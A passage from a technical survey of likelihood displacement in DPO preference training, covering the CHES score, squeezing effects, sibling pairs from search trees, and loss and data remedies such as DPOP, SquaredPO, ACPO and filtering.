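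When the two answers had opposite meanings, as in the last row, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer. When they had similar meanings, much of it could go to an answer that meant the opposite of both. IPO gave similar results, as did models without the initial fine-tuning.

The preferred branch can lose probability because of how a model computes token probabilities. The network converts the text so far into a vector, the *hidden embedding*, and each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector. A token's score is the inner product of the two, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's, which raises the score of any token whose output vector points in that direction.

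A made-up example with two coordinates shows how "Yes" can benefit. The first coordinate represents negative meaning and the second represents plainness, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1, −1) and "Yes" at (−1, 2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2), so the negative meaning cancels and only plainness remains. Moving the hidden embedding in this direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in the proportions 2, −2 and 4. "Yes" becomes more likely relative to "No", and the probability of "No" falls if "Yes" was more than twice as likely as "Never".

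Training also changes the output vectors, and this change alone always raises the preferred token's probability. In the real models, however, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors had a larger component at right angles to the preferred token's vector than along it.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues found the same problem in a more realistic setting. They trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two answers to every request, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. They always labeled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose when both answers were of the same kind.

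On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The models already refused most requests before this training, so more than 70% of the pairs compared two refusals, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rate. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model made little difference, which suggests that the harm came from comparing similar answers, regardless of how accurate the labels were.

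A search tree for an easy problem can produce a similar dataset. If most siblings lead to a correct answer, a rule that pairs the selected step with every sibling, as CPO's does, will mostly compare good steps with other good steps.

### The CHES score

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

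$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly and that the preferred one is more likely to lose probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score by training models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of its ranking. On UltraFeedback, the order of the groups matched the severity of displacement exactly in all three models. The preferred responses gained probability when models trained on low-scoring pairs. The number of edits between the two responses in a pair did not predict displacement.

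Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive a similar condition directly from the gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, the changes are approximately proportional to

$$\Delta \log\pi(y_w) \propto \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta \log\pi(y_l) \propto \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2.$$

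The preferred response therefore loses probability when the inner product of the gradients exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their cosine is 0.8, the inner product is 1.6. The preferred log-probability then changes by −0.6 units and the rejected one by −2.4, so the gap still grows by 1.8.

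If the preferred response has the larger gradient, both responses can gain probability instead. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns on summaries of forum posts, though they often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient.

### Pushing down an unlikely answer

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains where the probability goes by examining the part of the update that lowers the probability of the rejected response. When training lowers one token's score through the softmax function, every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most, and unlikely tokens can lose probability even though training doesn't lower their scores directly. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*, and it is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely.

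The table shows one large step on four possible tokens, with a step size of 2:

| Token | Before | After pushing down the rejected token only | After also pushing up the preferred token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Second likeliest | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Preferred | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Rejected | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

In the third column, the preferred token loses half its probability, although the rejected token had only 0.05 to give up.

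Ren and Sutherland found that preferred answers, rejected answers and paraphrases of both became less likely during DPO in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. To find what became more likely, they took the most probable token at each position, given the preceding words of the preferred answer. The log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This could explain why models repeat themselves after long preference training.

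The last column of the table shows the weakness of this explanation. When DPO pushes both tokens with equal force from the same context, the side effects on the other tokens' scores cancel and the preferred token gains. Razin and colleagues prove that this always happens for one-token answers if the hidden embedding stays fixed, so squeezing alone cannot explain displacement in that case. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defends the simplified setting by arguing that several of its effects also appear in real fine-tuning.

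Each position may be right about different tokens. At a fork, the model predicts both diverging tokens from the same context, so the side effects cancel. Later tokens of the rejected branch have contexts that never occur in the preferred branch, so nothing offsets the negative push there.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune on both the preferred and rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely. This made the model slightly worse at first, with a 47% win rate against the usual procedure. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

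Siblings that the current policy has just generated should need this remedy less, because they are already fairly likely. Negatives from a larger model, as in FastMCTS, or from hand-written heuristics, as in *Learning How to Cube*, may be much less likely. Repeated training on old trees can also make a likely negative unlikely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a training run that fits this pattern, in which the preferred log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected one fell throughout. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also attributes the problem to "easy negatives", because their gradients can stay large and noisy even when their loss is small.

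### What changes for siblings

No published experiment appears to have tracked displacement on sibling pairs from a search tree, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Razin and colleagues list *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) among the papers reporting that preferred and rejected responses both lost probability. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that preferred responses lost probability in models that process images and text. Some of their rejected answers continue from a cut-off preferred answer, as a sibling branch would, but the dataset mixes these with other kinds of pairs. The rest of this subsection is inference from the theory.

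The CHES score has a simple form for siblings. Let $S$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the shared prefix, and let $P$ and $N$ be the sums over the preferred and rejected remainders. Then $H_w = S+P$ and $H_l = S+N$, so

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S+P,\, S+N\rangle - \lVert S+P\rVert^2 = \langle S+P,\, N-P\rangle = \langle S,\, N-P\rangle + \langle P,\, N-P\rangle.$$

The prefix cancels from the DPO gradient, as an earlier section showed, but it stays in this score because the score concerns the probability of the whole path. The term $\langle P, N-P\rangle$ is the CHES score of the two remainders and indicates whether A will become less likely at the fork. The term $\langle S, N-P\rangle$ indicates whether the policy will become less likely to write the prefix that leads to the fork.

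Length strongly affects both terms. In the data Razin and colleagues examined, inner products between hidden embeddings were almost always positive. In the extreme case where every embedding is the same unit vector, a prefix of 100 tokens, a preferred step of 40 and a rejected step of 60 give a score of $140 \times 20 = 2{,}800$. Swapping the two step lengths would give −3,200, and removing the prefix from the original example would give 800. A long failed branch paired with a short successful one is therefore a likely case of displacement, and a long prefix makes the score more extreme.

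The CHES score probably exaggerates the effect of the prefix. It sets the coefficient of every inner product to 1, whereas in the full theory each coefficient depends on how unlikely the two tokens are under the model. A policy usually assigns high probability to most tokens in a prefix it generated, so their true coefficients should be small.

For filtering, Razin and colleagues use a version that replaces the sums with averages, which removes most of the effect of length. With siblings, this version has a different problem. If both paths are equally long and the prefix makes up a share $f$ of each, the score becomes

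$$(1-f)\,\big\langle f\bar S + (1-f)\bar P,\; \bar N - \bar P\big\rangle,$$

where the bars denote averages. With a prefix of 90%, the factor in front is 0.1, so the score is close to zero whatever the two remainders contain. A filter that keeps the lowest scores would then mostly keep pairs that fork early. Scoring only the remainders, with the prefix as context, avoids this.

CHES also cannot rank siblings that differ in a single token. The model predicts both tokens from the same hidden embedding, so $N$ equals $P$ and the score is zero. The output vectors then determine how the probabilities change, as with "No" and "Never".

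Similar siblings are probably common, since they address the same subproblem and the same model often writes them. But similarly worded siblings can still have a large utility gap. "50 × 101 = 5050" and "50 × 101 = 5150" differ in one digit, and only the first is correct. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, models trained on sibling pairs scored slightly higher on tests than models trained on independent pairs, so any additional displacement did not outweigh the benefits. However, they did not measure the probabilities of the preferred branches.

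A designer can check for displacement with little extra compute by recording the log-probabilities of the prefix, the preferred remainder and the rejected remainder separately during training. If the log-probability of the preferred remainder falls, the designer can sample new steps at the same forks to see what replaced it.

### Changing the loss

The simplest remedy adds a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w \mid x)$, which is smaller when the preferred branch is more likely. DPOP, a loss that Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty inside the DPO loss only when the preferred branch falls below its reference probability. If $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the two branches to the reference policy, the DPOP margin is

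$$\beta\big[\rho_w - \rho_l - \lambda\max(0, -\rho_w)\big].$$

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. KL belongs to a family of penalties that average a function $f(t)$ over responses sampled from the reference policy, where $t$ is the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. For KL, $f(t) = t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The minimum matters because the DPO loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, every response in the dataset could end up with at most 37% of its reference probability, as long as some response outside the dataset had an equal or higher reward.

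Pipano and colleagues therefore require $f$ to have its minimum at 1 or above. They chose $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which gives a loss called SquaredPO with the margin

$$\beta\left[\frac{\log t_w}{t_w} - \frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right].$$

The next table shows these losses for the reference, ideal and displaced policies from the first table. It also includes soft targets and the regression method, DVO, with its errors for A and C added together.

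| Loss for A and C | Reference | Ideal | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| DPO plus a supervised term, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| DPOP, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.26 |
| SquaredPO | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.00002 |
| Soft target, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| DVO, exact parent value | 0.16 | 0 | 0.53 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the supervised term makes the displaced policy worse than the ideal policy, but still better than the reference policy. Removing its advantage over the reference policy would take a weight of about 0.47. A weight that large can interfere with what DPO is meant to teach, as a smaller one did in Qian's essay experiment. In the refusal experiment, however, a supervised term prevented the fall in refusals.

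DPOP gives the displaced policy a much higher loss than the reference policy. Displacement can still lower the loss if the rejected branch's probability falls far enough. With $\lambda = 5$, halving A's probability lowers the loss only if C's probability falls by a factor of more than 64.

SquaredPO has almost no loss at the displaced policy, so the condition on $f$ does not guarantee protection against displacement. Any protection has to come from how training proceeds. If C falls to a fifth of its reference probability while A stays the same, the loss is already only 0.02, and there is little pressure to continue. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of forum posts and report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance. Oddly, once the preferred response is more than $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as under the reference policy, making it even more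 likely increases the loss.

Huang and colleagues weaken only the push against the rejected response. Their margin is $r_w - \alpha r_l$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards and

$$\alpha = \frac{r_w - \tau}{r_l}, \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1}.$$

The target $\tau$ grows with the combined length of the two responses. The update treats $\alpha$ as a constant. With a target of 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.74 at the displaced policy, so the push against C has 74% of its usual strength relative to the push for A. In the earlier example with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, the preferred response stops losing probability once $\alpha$ drops below 0.625.

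Until the reward gap reaches the target, $\alpha$ is normally 1 and the update has the same form as in DPO, so ACPO limits displacement but does not prevent it from starting. Huang and colleagues tested ACPO on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and report that the reward of the preferred responses stopped declining and that ACPO generally beat DPO, IPO and other baselines on image-understanding benchmarks.

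Weakening the negative push can also have a downside. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that the negative part of DPO shapes the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training. This may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

For siblings, these changes also affect the shared prefix. The supervised term trains the prefix if it covers the whole path. When $\alpha$ is below 1, ACPO's margin contains the prefix's implicit reward multiplied by $1-\alpha$, so training raises the prefix's probability. The prefix also no longer cancels in DPOP and SquaredPO, at least after the preferred path has fallen below its reference probability. To train only the decision at the fork, a designer has to compute all of these losses on the remainders of the paths.

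### Changing the data

Filtering removes the most similar preference pairs without changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when they kept more.

The filter leaves at least 85% of the data unused, and Razin and colleagues haven't shown that it helps with general instruction following. In a search tree, it could also remove the pairs that isolate a decisive error, such as the one-digit difference in 50 × 101. Filtering by utility gap keeps these pairs however similar their branches are, so it can't replace this filter.

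*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to use these pairs. Its method, ComPO, applies DPO or a similar loss to the clearer pairs. For the others, it makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. This tests the two probabilities separately, whereas DPO needs only their difference to grow. Chen and colleagues report higher win rates than existing methods on several model families, and changes in likelihood consistent with less displacement.

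### Soft targets and regression

Soft targets limit displacement but do not prevent it. For a label $q$, the update has the same direction as in DPO, and its size is proportional to $q - \sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is the shift in the log ratio of the two branches' probabilities. For A over C with $\gamma = 1$, the first update is 38% as large as in DPO, and the updates stop when $h$ reaches 1.6. In a related result, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that one step of DPO raises a response's likelihood when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model implies.

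Suppose the preferred branch, A, loses one unit of log-probability for every three units by which the gap grows, as in the gradient example. When the shift reaches 1.6, A has lost 41% of its probability. Under plain DPO, training could continue to a shift of 5, where A would have lost 81%.

Soft targets on all three pairs determine the ratios between the probabilities of A, B and C, but not their sum. If 60% of the probability moved to steps that the search never sampled, A, B and C could have probabilities of 0.17, 0.14 and 0.09 and still meet every target. IPO and SVPO have the same limitation, because their squared errors also apply to differences between branches.

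DVO is an exception because each step has its own target. If A's probability falls below its target, the loss rises regardless of C's probability. But overestimating the parent's value lowers every target. If that value were estimated at 0.95, A's target would be 0.18, below its reference probability of 0.2, so DVO would train the policy to make A less likely.
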